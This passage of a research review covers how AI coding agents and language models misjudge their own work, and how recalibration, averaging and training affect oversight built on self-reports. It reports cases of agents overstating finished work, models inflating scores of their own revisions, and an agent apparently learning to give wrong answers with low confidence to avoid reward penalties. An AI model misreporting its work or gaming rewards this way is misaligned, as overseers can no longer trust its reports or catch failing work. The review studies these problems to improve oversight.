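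*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* proposes a test of the scoring itself. An evaluator would get the same work records with three different reports, one overstated, one faithful and one too cautious. The score for the work should be the same each time, and the faithful report should get the highest score for reporting. A scheme that only penalises false claims would fail this test, because it would give full marks to an agent that claimed almost nothing. In the tooltip case, withdrawing the whole claim would remove the error but also hide the places where the agent had added the tooltip.

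## What recalibration, averaging and training repair

Subtracting a constant from an agent's assessments of its own work removes consistent bias, and averaging repeated assessments reduces run-to-run noise. If a correction makes the assessments more accurate, that suggests which kind of error the agent was making, but isn't proof, because one correction can reduce more than one kind.

### Fitting a curve to past reports

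Platt scaling, which Kaddour and colleagues applied to the GPT-5.2-Codex reviews, turns a report q into

corrected report = 1 / (1 + e^−(slope × L + shift)), where L = ln(q / (1 − q))

L is the logarithm of the odds. It is zero for a report of 50%, positive above that and negative below. One chooses the slope and the shift that make the corrected reports fit a set of past outcomes best. The shift moves all the reports up or down, and a slope below 1 pulls them closer together. (Some versions use q itself in place of L.)

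In the first worked example, the agent's 90% claims came true 60% of the time and its 60% claims came true 40% of the time. The best fit has a slope of 0.45 and a shift of −0.59, which turns 90% into 60% and 60% into 40%. A report of 80% would become 51%. On the same patches, the signed error falls from +25 points to zero and the Brier score falls from 0.31 to 0.24, but the AUROC stays at 0.60. Reporting 50% every time would give a Brier score of 0.25, so even without the bias, the agent's reports give little information about individual patches.

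A correction preserves the ranking only if its slope is positive. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) uses the sign of the slope to check confidence scores. The slope was negative for one combination of model and input type, so higher confidence went with more wrong answers. A correction with a negative slope reverses the ranking, so an AUROC of 0.40 becomes 0.60.

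Temperature scaling, a simpler method, sets the shift to zero and fits only the slope. It can't move a report from above 50% to below it, which matters when a model is nearly certain and usually wrong. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) compared the methods on eleven small models. For Gemma3-1B on a set of science questions, temperature scaling cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.69 to 0.26, and Platt scaling cut it to 0.03. A larger model, Gemma3-12B, got 89% of the same questions right, but its AUROC was 0.51, so even recalibrated reports would barely help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

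Recalibration can reduce an agent's error even when the agent has no directional bias. Agent B, for example, adds or subtracts 0.2 at random, yet the best possible recalibration halves its mean squared error from 0.04 to 0.02. B reports 100% only on tasks with a true rate of 80%, and 0% only on tasks with a true rate of 20%, so moving these reports toward the middle makes them more accurate. The average signed error is therefore a better test for directional bias than a gain from recalibration.

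### When the correction no longer fits

A fitted curve describes one model on one mix of tasks with one prompt. Suppose the agent above moves to harder work, where 20% of its patches pass instead of 50%, but it still gives 90% confidence to 60% of the good patches and 40% of the bad ones, and 60% confidence to all the others. Patches rated at 90% now pass 27% of the time, and those rated at 60% pass 14% of the time. The old correction still changes these ratings to 60% and 40%, so the corrected ratings are 29 percentage points too high on average.

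If the new work had instead brought fewer 90% reports, and reports at each confidence level had come true as often as before, the old curve would still be right. Statisticians call the earlier change label shift, and this one is a simple case of covariate shift. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), which audits the recalibration of AI judges across subject areas, treats the two as separate hypotheses to test. They need different remedies, and you can't tell which has happened from a fall in the success rate alone.

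Changing the prompt can have the same effect. The bug-finding prompt lowered the average overestimate of the GPT-5.2-Codex reviews from 39 to 26 points, so subtracting the original 39 points would have left those reviews 13 points too low.

Giving an agent a different tool can also have this effect. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-3B's average confidence without tools, with a tool through prompting alone, and after training to use the tool. The comparison used only questions the model got wrong under all three conditions.

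| Questions | Tool | No tool | Tool, prompting only | Tool, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Web search | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| HotpotQA | Web search | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| AIME 2024 | Code interpreter | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| MATH-500 | Code interpreter | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while running code made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues suggest that a search nearly always returns something, whether or not it answers the question, while faulty code often produces an error message. The search questions were also factual, while the code questions were mathematical. A model that is 87% confident in its wrong answers is still badly overconfident.

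A correction chosen for one set of forecasts can make another set less accurate. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) multiplied the log-odds of AI forecasts of real events by √3, which turns a forecast of 70% into 81%. An earlier study had used that value because language models tended to hedge towards 50%. On the new forecasts, it made the Brier score 1.7% worse.

Refitting doesn't take much data. *Pinocchio* (2026) estimates a model's uncertainty from outside the model. On subjects left out of its training, Platt scaling with about 100 labelled examples cut its expected calibration error from 0.27 to 0.05, but did not restore the discrimination lost on those subjects.

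A further step is to fit a separate curve to each group of tasks. If an agent overrates database patches by 40 points and interface patches by 10, separate curves will move many database patches below interface patches, so the AUROC can change. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) did this with clusters of similar cases, using confidence scores that included token probabilities, and got better calibration than with a single curve. The method can correct task-specific error that a group shares, but not error peculiar to one task, and it needs past outcomes for every group.

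### Averaging repeated answers

In the notation of the three-part split, averaging M independent answers to the same question gives

mean squared error = m² + variance of b_i + (variance of e_ir) / M

Only the last term shrinks. If the noise in any two answers has correlation ρ, perhaps because the agent can see what it said before, the last term becomes

(variance of e_ir) × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / M)

With a correlation of 0.5, ten answers still leave 55% of the noise variance, and no number of answers can bring it below 50%.

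Measured gains from averaging have been small. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model to state its confidence, then had it assess the same answer several times and averaged the assessments. The Brier score improved only modestly over seven question sets, because the assessments of most answers hardly differed. In *REHEARSE*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried a related method on four models, taking five answers to each question and using the level of agreement as the confidence. The average ECE fell from 0.31 to 0.30 and the Brier score from 0.32 to 0.30. Both results suggest that most of the error in the models' confidence reports was persistent.

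Asking a second model can remove some of the persistent error too. Let P₁ and P₂ be two models' persistent squared errors (m² plus the variance of b_i), V₁ and V₂ their noise variances, and S the average product of their persistent errors on the same task. Then

- two answers from the first model have a mean squared error of P₁ + V₁/2
- one answer from each model, averaged, has a mean squared error of (P₁ + P₂ + 2S + V₁ + V₂) / 4.

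Averaging one assessment from each of two models gives a lower mean squared error than averaging two from the first model when P₂ + V₂ + 2S is less than 3P₁ + V₁. Here P is a model's mean squared persistent error, V is the variance of its assessments across repeated runs, and S is the average product of the two models' persistent errors. If the models have the same P and V, using both is better whenever their persistent errors differ at all. A worse second model can also help. Suppose P₁ is 0.04, V₁ is 0.02, P₂ is 0.06 and V₂ is 0.03. Asking the first model twice gives an error of 0.05. Using both models lowers this to 0.043 if they rarely misjudge the same tasks (S = 0.01), but raises it to 0.058 if they usually do (S = 0.04).

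Averaging several models' assessments does not remove a bias they share. The three models that Kaddour and colleagues tested overrated finished patches by 34 to 55 points, so an average of their ratings would also be too high. It makes sense to subtract each model's own bias before combining the results.

### Keeping the highest score

Repeated revision can make a model's bias worse if the model keeps only the versions it scores higher. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini, revise their own work for ten rounds. Each model scored every new version and kept it only if the score had gone up. A graduate student then rated samples of three models' translations from Yoruba on the same 25-point scale the models had used.

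| Model | Overrating before revision (points) | Overrating after ten rounds (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 19.6 | 21.9 |

The human ratings showed no measurable improvement in the translations. In one example, GPT-4 gave its second revision a perfect score, but the human rating was 11 points below perfect, the same as for the first draft.

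Xu and colleagues describe this as the models' growing preference for their own output. Some of the growth could be noise. If the translations never improve and every self-score contains independent random error, the highest of eleven scores will be about 1.6 standard deviations above the average. Choosing the version with the highest score would then turn random error into consistent overrating. But this selection effect can't explain the 8 to 20 points of overrating before the first revision. Scoring the final versions again would separate the two explanations, because a score raised by chance would seldom recur.

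Larger models overrated themselves less in the same study, and accurate outside feedback also reduced the bias. Unaided self-revision still looks risky in later work. Fang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues in which repeated self-improvement could worsen ECE. Scoring without revision seems less harmful, since the bias that Buvanesh and colleagues measured levelled off with more rounds of scoring.

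### Rewards for sounding sure

Some of the bias comes from training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model to predict which of two responses people would prefer, then train the language model to earn high rewards from it. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether stated confidence affects the scores these reward models give. The researchers made two copies of each response and added a random confidence of 7 to 10 out of 10 to one and 0 to 3 to the other. The reward models consistently scored the confident copy higher, even when people had rejected the response.

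A reward like this pushes confidence up on every task, whatever the quality of the answer, so it should create directional bias. Leng and colleagues also compared models before and after this kind of training. The models' confidence in their answers to common-sense questions varied widely before training and clustered near the top of the scale afterwards.

One of the two remedies they propose removes the stated confidence before scoring the response, and then adjusts the reward:

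reward = score + 2 × (score − recent average score) × (confidence − 0.5)

A response that scores one point above the recent average gains a point at 100% confidence and loses one at 0%, and the reverse applies to a response one point below the average. The other remedy retrains the reward model to score good responses higher when they state high confidence and bad responses higher when they state low confidence. With Llama3-8B on school mathematics problems, this cut the ECE by 6.4 percentage points compared with ordinary training and raised accuracy by 2.7 percentage points.

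Rewarding only correct answers causes a similar problem, because a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, whatever confidence the model states. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts. The model answered 63% correctly, with an ECE and a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, the same figures it would get by always stating 100% confidence.

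### Rewards for accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues' alternative, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), subtracts a Brier penalty:

reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 or 0. If an answer has probability p of being right, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence of exactly p, which gives an expected reward of p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

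A logarithmic penalty also rewards honest confidence, but it has no upper limit, so it can favor deliberately wrong answers. An answer with a 10% chance of being right earns −0.23 on average when the stated confidence is 10%, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% earns zero.

On HotpotQA, RLCR lowered the ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 and raised the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69, while accuracy fell by less than a point. On six other question sets, the ECE fell from 0.46 to 0.21 and the AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.68. Recalibration couldn't have produced the gains in AUROC, so training must have added information to the reports. Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. Prompting the model trained only on correctness to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model reached 0.09 without that analysis.

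Xuan and colleagues tried the same reward on agents that search for answers. These are the results for Qwen2.5-3B on Natural Questions:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for correct answers and format | 43% | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| The same, with temperature scaling afterwards | 43% | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| RLCR reward | 22% | 0.09 | 0.94 |
| Xuan and colleagues' reward | 46% | 0.30 | 0.70 |

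The RLCR agent's stated confidence was a very good guide to when it was wrong, but the agent was wrong far more often. Under the RLCR reward, right and wrong answers both earn zero if the stated confidence is 0%, and Xuan and colleagues think the agent learned to avoid penalties by giving wrong answers with low confidence. Their own reward gives every right answer at least 1 and every wrong answer at most 0. A larger Qwen model trained with the RLCR reward became slightly more accurate on these questions, so that reward doesn't always reduce accuracy. Temperature scaling looks weak in the table partly because Xuan and colleagues fixed the temperature at 1.5 instead of fitting it, though no temperature would have changed the AUROC.

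### Confidence values that training never tries

In September 2026, Wang, Luo and colleagues found a limit to these rewards in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model says. Before this training, Qwen3-8B and two other models gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses, even though many of their answers were wrong. They prove that training pushes a model towards or away from a confidence value in proportion to how often the model already uses it. If a model says "20%" once in a thousand responses, training can hardly teach it when 20% is right.

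After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B still relied on a few high values, and its confidence varied much less than its accuracy.

| Benchmark | Accuracy | Average confidence | Error (points) | ECE (points) | ECE with CalibSFT first (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 91% | about 84% | about −6 | 7.5 | 3.9 |
| MinervaMath | 52% | 75% | +23.0 | 23.1 | 12.0 |
| LiveBench reasoning | 32% | 61% | +29.1 | 29.1 | 7.8 |
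| NQOpen | 23% | 76% | +52.4 | 52.4 | 30.9 |

This is the hard-easy pattern again. A constant that fixed NQOpen would leave the model almost 60 points underconfident on MATH-500.

As a remedy, Wang, Luo and colleagues propose CalibSFT, a round of training on examples before reinforcement learning starts. The model answers each question 50 times, and each answer gets a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model gets a question right 20% of the time, right answers get a target of 60% and wrong ones 10%, so the average target across all 50 answers is 20%. The training set contains equally many examples of each target value, so the model practises the whole confidence scale. It learns reasoning only from the right answers, but confidence from all of them.

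Adding CalibSFT before RLCR lowered the average ECE on eight mathematics benchmarks from 14.5 to 8.6 points and raised the average AUROC from 0.82 to 0.86. On eight benchmarks outside mathematics, the ECE fell from 31.2 to 18.2 points, but the AUROC rose only from 0.69 to 0.71, so the improvement there was mostly in the overall level of reported confidence.

CalibSFT on its own could overshoot. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the original model got 94% right with an ECE of 3 points. After CalibSFT it got 95% right, but its ECE rose to 31 points. A model that is right 95% of the time can be overconfident by at most 5 points, so nearly all of that error was underconfidence. The reinforcement learning that followed brought the ECE back to 3 points.

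Averaging did little to improve the RLCR model's calibration. Wang, Luo and colleagues took several responses to each question, chose the most common answer, and averaged the confidence of the responses that gave it. The ECE rose from 14.5 to 17.6 points on the mathematics benchmarks and fell from 31.2 to 30.5 on the others. Majority voting also made the answers more accurate, which complicates the comparison, but the results give no sign that noise caused much of the miscalibration.

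### Reports stuck near the maximum

Small models' confidence reports can be so uniformly high that there is almost no variation for recalibration to use. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, asked seven models 524 trivia questions each. On average, 92% of the confidence reports were 95% or higher, and two models never went below 50%. The AUROCs ranged from 0.53 to 0.68 and depended on the few reports below the ceiling.

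If a model says 95% about two answers, a fitted curve can't separate them, because it must give both the same corrected value. Averaging repeated ratings can't separate them either if the model says 95% every time. It could help a little if the model said 90% slightly more often on questions it got wrong, because that difference could show up over many ratings but not in a single one. Cacioli always used the model's most likely output, so the experiment couldn't detect such a difference.

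When the format changed to offer ten verbal categories from "No chance" to "Almost certain", five of the seven models fell below 5% accuracy on questions they had mostly answered correctly before.

The models' internal activations may have contained better information than their stated confidence did. In a second study, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), Cacioli found that the stated confidence of Gemma 3 4B had an AUROC of 0.55 on trivia, while a simple classifier using the model's internal activations reached 0.84.

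Cacioli then tried to train the model to report its own consistency. Gemma answered each of 2,000 questions ten times, and the target confidence ran from 5% if no answer was right to 95% if all ten were. Counting right answers requires an answer key, so the targets measured more than agreement between answers. Following a preregistered plan, Cacioli kept only questions where the most common answer was right. Nearly all the remaining targets were high, so the model had no examples of low confidence to learn from. After training, its AUROC fell to 0.51 and its accuracy fell from 57% to 50%.

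After seeing the failure, Cacioli included all 2,000 questions, and the AUROC reached 0.77. A control with the same targets shuffled at random stayed at 0.50. Accuracy again dropped to 50%, and the model now reported confidence of either 5% or 95%, about equally often. Answers at 95% were right 77% of the time, and answers at 5% were right 22% of the time. Average confidence therefore almost matched average accuracy, so the directional bias had nearly disappeared, but both confidence levels were about 17 points too extreme. Platt scaling could easily correct this because the reports now helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

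### Showing a model its own record

Developers can also give a model its past results in the prompt, which requires no training. In REHEARSE, Fang and colleagues had each model answer 50 questions designed to trip it up and state its confidence in each answer, which they scored with points. A model that reported 90% confidence gained 55 points if it was right and lost 87 if it was wrong. At 99%, it gained 60 or lost 187. Before every new question, they then showed the model its full record, with a running note of whether it was overconfident, and told it to think step by step.

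The expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.31 to 0.13 on average across four models and three benchmarks. A comparison of the parts shows that much of the drop came from the instruction to reason.

| Prompt | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64% | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| With the record | 63% | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 78% | 0.17 | 0.69 |
| With both | 77% | 0.13 | 0.68 |

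Step-by-step reasoning made the answers more accurate, which brings accuracy closer to a high stated confidence even if the confidence doesn't change. Adding the record lowered the ECE by a further 0.04 but also slightly lowered the AUROC. For OpenAI's o3-mini, the record alone cut the ECE from 0.10 to 0.08, while the AUROC dropped from 0.72 to 0.68. In these cases the record worked much like a fitted correction, bringing overall confidence closer to accuracy without helping to separate right answers from wrong ones. A record of 50 answers to other questions can teach a model that it is usually too sure, but it gives little information about whether the next answer is right.

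## How each kind of error affects oversight that relies on self-reports

How much harm an error does depends on how people use the report. A manager who adds up an agent's estimates to track a project can mostly ignore random errors. But if someone always picks the patch with the highest score, the same random errors make the chosen patches' scores consistently too high.

### Adding up progress across many tasks

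Suppose an agent works on 100 tasks, and its manager adds up the stated probabilities to estimate how many will succeed. If every report is 0.2 too high, this bias makes the total 20 too high. If each report instead has an independent random error with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.2, the errors mostly cancel, and this noise typically shifts the total by about 0.2 × √100, or 2 tasks. Over 10,000 tasks, the bias makes the total 2,000 too high, while the noise typically shifts it by about 20.

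Task-specific errors cancel in the same way if they are independent, but related tasks may share them. Suppose the 100 tasks come from ten repositories, and the agent misjudges all ten tasks in a repository by the same amount, which varies between repositories with the same standard deviation of 0.2. The total is then typically off by 10 × 0.2 × √10, or about 6 tasks, and asking the agent again would not reduce this error.

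Flat reports, which give every task the same probability of success, don't harm estimates of the total number of successes. If half of the tasks succeed and the agent gives each one a 50% chance, the estimated total is correct, even though the reports can't help identify which tasks failed.

A constant bias doesn't affect comparisons of totals over time. If an agent's self-reports add up to 70 completed tasks in March and 75 in April, and both totals are 20 too high, the agent did complete 5 more tasks in April. But if the March total is 20 too high and the April total is 25 too high, the reports show the same gain even though the agent completed the same number of tasks in both months.

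### Accepting work above a threshold

Suppose an agent produces 400 patches in four equal groups. Each patch has a 20% chance of passing in the first group, 40% in the second, 60% in the third and 80% in the fourth, so on average 200 patches pass. The team accepts any patch the agent rates at 70% or higher and has a person review the rest.

| Reports | Accepted | Accepted but failing | Reviewed but working |
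|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| Always 0.2 too high | 200 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.2 too high or too low at random | 100 | 30 | 130 |
| Always 50% | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Always 75% | 400 | 200 | 0 |

The bias triples the number of failing patches that are accepted but halves the number of needless reviews, while noise moderately increases both. Comparing the two errors requires a weight for each kind of mistake. A 70% cut-off makes sense if accepting a failing patch counts as 7 units of loss and reviewing a working one counts as 3. With those weights, the total loss is 500 with accurate reports and 600 if every patch is reviewed. The bias and the noise each raise the loss to 600, so either one cancels the whole benefit of having reports.

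Raising the cut-off to 90% makes the leaning reports as useful as accurate ones. Averaging three independent answers reduces the cost of the noisy reports to 525, which recovers three-quarters of the benefit. Neither remedy makes flat reports informative. Because a flat report gives every patch the same number, an agent that moved from always reporting 65% to always reporting 75% would take the team from reviewing every patch to reviewing none.

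### Sending doubtful cases to a person

Reviewers often don't have time to check everything. If one person can check 200 of the 400 patches and starts with those that have the lowest reports, a constant bias makes no difference because it doesn't change the order. The reviewer checks 140 of the 200 failures whether the reports are accurate or all 0.2 too high. With random errors of 0.2, the reviewer checks 130 failures. If every patch has the same report, the reviewer checks 100, the same as when picking patches at random.

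Persistent task-specific errors can do more damage than noise of the same size. Suppose the agent reports 40% for the patches with true chances of 20% and 60%, and 60% for the other two groups. Every report is again off by 20 percentage points, but the reviewer now reaches only 120 failures, and repeating the question would not improve the order.

Some overseers ask for a verdict instead of a probability. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested how reliable such verdicts are for ten agents that work by typing commands. They found the point at which each agent first had a complete solution, rebuilt that solution by replaying the recorded commands, and ran the official tests on it. They then compared the results with those of the agent's own checks.

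When an agent's checks found an error, the solution was wrong 93% of the time, but when they found none, it was right only 52% of the time. Reported errors were more reliable than clean results largely because most of the solutions were wrong. The agents detected 61% of wrong solutions and cleared 90% of right ones, which implies that only about 31% of the first solutions were right. If 80% had been right and the agents had checked them equally well, a clean result would have been correct about 90% of the time and a reported error only about 61% of the time. An overseer therefore needs to know the failure rate on the work at hand before deciding which verdicts to trust.

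Narrower questions may get better answers. According to *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026), agents' confidence was reliable for a requirement that a reviewer had challenged, but not for a whole patch. The evidence is a sharp drop in the Brier score. Part of that drop could be because single requirements are easier to predict, for example if agents meet most of them.

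### Choosing the best of several attempts

A common way to use self-scores is to have an agent make several attempts and submit the one it rates highest. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that when people choose the option with the highest estimated value, the estimate for that option is too high on average, even if every estimate is unbiased.

Suppose an agent scores ten attempts that all have a true quality of 0.60, and its scores are unbiased but contain independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the ten scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, or about 0.75, so it overstates the quality of the work by about 0.15. Halving the noise halves the overstatement to about 0.08. With the original noise but only three attempts, the highest score is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, so it overstates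 quality by about 0.085.

The optimizer's curse doesn't depend on the attempts being equally good. Ben-Haim (2019) gives a short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. The chosen attempt scores at least as high as the truly best attempt, and its quality is at most as high. Its score minus its quality is therefore at least as large as the same difference for the best attempt. Because the scores are unbiased, the best attempt's difference averages zero, so the chosen attempt's score can't understate its quality on average.

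Choosing the highest score can still be the right decision. If the attempts' true quality has a standard deviation of s and the noise a standard deviation of e, both normal, then

expected quality of the winner = average quality + s² / (s² + e²) × (winning score − average score)

With s and e both at 0.1, the winning score among ten attempts is about 0.22 above the average. Selection improves the work by 0.11 and overstates its quality by another 0.11. If e falls to 0.05, the improvement rises to 0.14 and the overstatement falls to 0.03. Smith and Winkler's remedy for the overstatement is for the decision maker to treat each estimate as noisy evidence and pull it towards what one would have expected beforehand.

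Here, "noise" means any error that differs between the attempts. An error shared by all ten scores raises or lowers them together, so it doesn't affect the choice. But if an agent consistently misreads one of the patches as correct, that patch can be chosen every time. Averaging repeated scores removes only the part of the optimizer's curse that comes from run-to-run noise. Smith and Winkler's correction for the rest requires some knowledge of how large the persistent errors are.

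Self-improving systems repeat this selection many times. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scored better on a test set. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites were real improvements. With 16 test questions, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on questions the system had not used for selection. With 256 questions, it was 1 to 5 points higher. The scores came from answer keys rather than the models' opinions, so overconfidence can't explain the difference.

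The scores also have to distinguish between attempts at the same task. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, used GPT-5 to choose the best of four chatbot responses to each of 5,000 prompts. The scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference ratings over the whole data set, but choosing by them achieved only 21% of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought. Much of that correlation came from some prompts getting better responses than others, which doesn't help with choosing among responses to the same prompt. Within prompts, the correlation was 0.27, and two-thirds of the pairs of responses had tied scores.

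GPT-5 achieved 61% of the possible improvement when it compared two responses directly, and 21% when it chose from the same pairs by scoring each response separately. The 61% is somewhat inflated because some of the pairs included a deliberately bad response.

### Why agreement can be weak evidence

A second reviewer helps only if it doesn't always make the same errors as the first. Suppose half of an agent's patches work, and a reviewing model approves 90% of the working patches and 30% of the failing ones. An approved patch then has a 75% chance of working. If a second reviewer is equally accurate and makes independent errors, a patch that both approve has a 90% chance of working. If the second reviewer is a copy that always gives the same verdict, the chance stays at 75%.

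Most pairs of models fall between these extremes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula for the chance that two models both accept a false claim:

chance that both accept it = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the chances that each model accepts a false claim, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With error rates of 10% and 5%, independent models would both accept 0.5% of false claims. A correlation of 0.3 raises that to about 2.5%, and the maximum possible is 5%. In the patch example, if the reviewers' errors had a correlation of 0.5 on both working and failing patches, a patch approved by both would have an 81% chance of working, only six percentage points higher than a patch approved by one.

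In November 2026, Gorbett and colleagues measured these correlations for 15 open models that judged whether claims were true. After adjusting for the models' tendency to answer yes, they found that on three of the data sets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. The figure was below 3% on a set of simple factual statements.

Choosing models from different families helped surprisingly little. With one method of reading the models' judgments from their internal activations, the average correlation fell from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, the share rose slightly. The correlation is only one term in the formula, and the models' accuracy matters at least as much.

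Larger panels have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For k judges with an average error correlation of φ,

effective number of independent votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

The correlation between the nine judges was 0.39, so they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar judges could not raise that above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

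Some of these shared errors may be reasonable minority readings. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen, and Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagreed. But the panel of nine models was worth only 2.0 independent votes on a different test, where judges picked the better of two responses.

Better models may share more errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. The overlap was larger for more accurate models, even after accounting for their developer and size. When one model's answers served as the key for marking another's, shared errors counted as correct. This inflated the scores of weaker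 models, especially those from the same company as the model that supplied the key.

Models also share errors in specialised work. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the vote couldn't identify which one.

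Agreement between repeated runs of one model is even weaker evidence of correctness, because the runs share all of the model's persistent errors. It mostly shows that run-to-run noise is low. Different models can also share a bias. For example, three coding models agreed on predictions of success that were nearly all wrong. Disagreement is more useful, since at least one of two conflicting verdicts must be wrong.

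### What people do with confident reports

Oversight also depends on how people respond to a confident answer. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) showed bilingual volunteers difficult geography questions and the opening words of an AI system's reply, such as "I think it's". The volunteers chose whether to rely on the system or look up the answer, and on average they relied on strongly confident replies 65% of the time.

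Rathi and colleagues multiplied this reliance rate by the share of strongly confident answers that were wrong. For GPT-4o, about 15% of such answers were wrong, so a person would rely on a wrong one about 10% of the time. For the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the figure was about 40%. The calculation assumes that people can't tell right answers from wrong ones. That was true in the experiment, because they never saw the answers, but an engineer reading a patch may notice that something is wrong. The error rates also came from a different set of questions.

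Making the models hedge more didn't necessarily make people more careful. GPT-4o used far more uncertain phrases in Japanese than in English, but the volunteers were also more willing to rely on such phrases in Japanese. An overseer who replaces "this works" with "this probably works" should therefore check whether people review more patches as a result. A fixed rule, such as reviewing every patch whose corrected confidence is below 80%, doesn't depend on how readers interpret the wording.

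### Whether models act on their own self-knowledge

An agent that can tell when it is likely to fail might be able to ask for help on its own. *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tested 16 models on tasks that combined two subjects. Earlier tests had identified each model's weak subjects. The main measure was the share of task parts in those weak subjects that the model got wrong without deferring to a tool or a person.

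| Condition | Confident failures in weak subjects |
|---|---|
| No extra information | 60.0% |
| Model sees its own scores by subject | 60.5% |
| Model sees its scores and is told to act on them | 51.4% |
| Outside software decides what to defer | 14.3% |

Showing models their own record made no difference, and instructions helped only a little. Wang concludes that developers should measure a model's abilities from outside and enforce the limits with separate software.

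The 14.3% makes the software look better than it is, because deferred work never counts as a confident failure. Software that deferred everything would score zero. About 39% of the deferrals were unnecessary, because the model would have succeeded by itself. When the deferred parts went to a helper that was right only half the time, the overall success rate rose from 37% to 47.5%, a much smaller improvement than the fall in confident failures suggests. The test included only one leading proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

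Other evidence suggests that models do act on their confidence when they are given the option to decline a question. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, first measured four models' confidence on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then repeated the questions with an option not to answer. The models were more likely to decline questions they had been less confident about. In one model, Gemma 3 27B, the researchers also altered the internal activations associated with confidence. Raising confidence made the model decline less often, and lowering it had the opposite effect.

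The two results are compatible. Kumaran and colleagues told the models to be very careful and to decline if no answer was clearly correct, while the models in *MIRROR*'s first condition had no such instruction. Confidence about one question also differs from a table of past scores by subject, which a model has to apply to the task at hand. A model that acts consistently on its confidence will still go ahead with bad work if that confidence is too high, as Barkan and colleagues' contractors did when they accepted nearly every contract at first.

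### When a correction stops working

The case for using self-reports is that they can be useful without being accurate. An overseer can subtract a consistent bias, or use only the ranking of the scores, as with the research problems in Khaitan and colleagues' study.

Both uses assume that past errors predict future ones. A correction can fail after a model update, as it can after a change of prompt or tool, but there is little direct evidence about how often this happens. Claude Opus 4.8 overrated its programs and Claude Opus 5 usually underrated its own, but the question and the difficulty of the tests relative to the model's ability also changed.

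Rewarding favorable reports can also create bias. Training can do this because reward models tend to score confident answers higher, and Rathi and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes some of language models' overconfidence to users' preference for certainty. Selection can create bias even without training. Suppose a company tries ten equally capable agents whose biases average zero, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and keeps the one that reports the most success over a large set of tasks. Because of the optimizer's curse, the company should expect that agent to overstate its success rate by about 15 points, and the same bias will be present in all its later reports.

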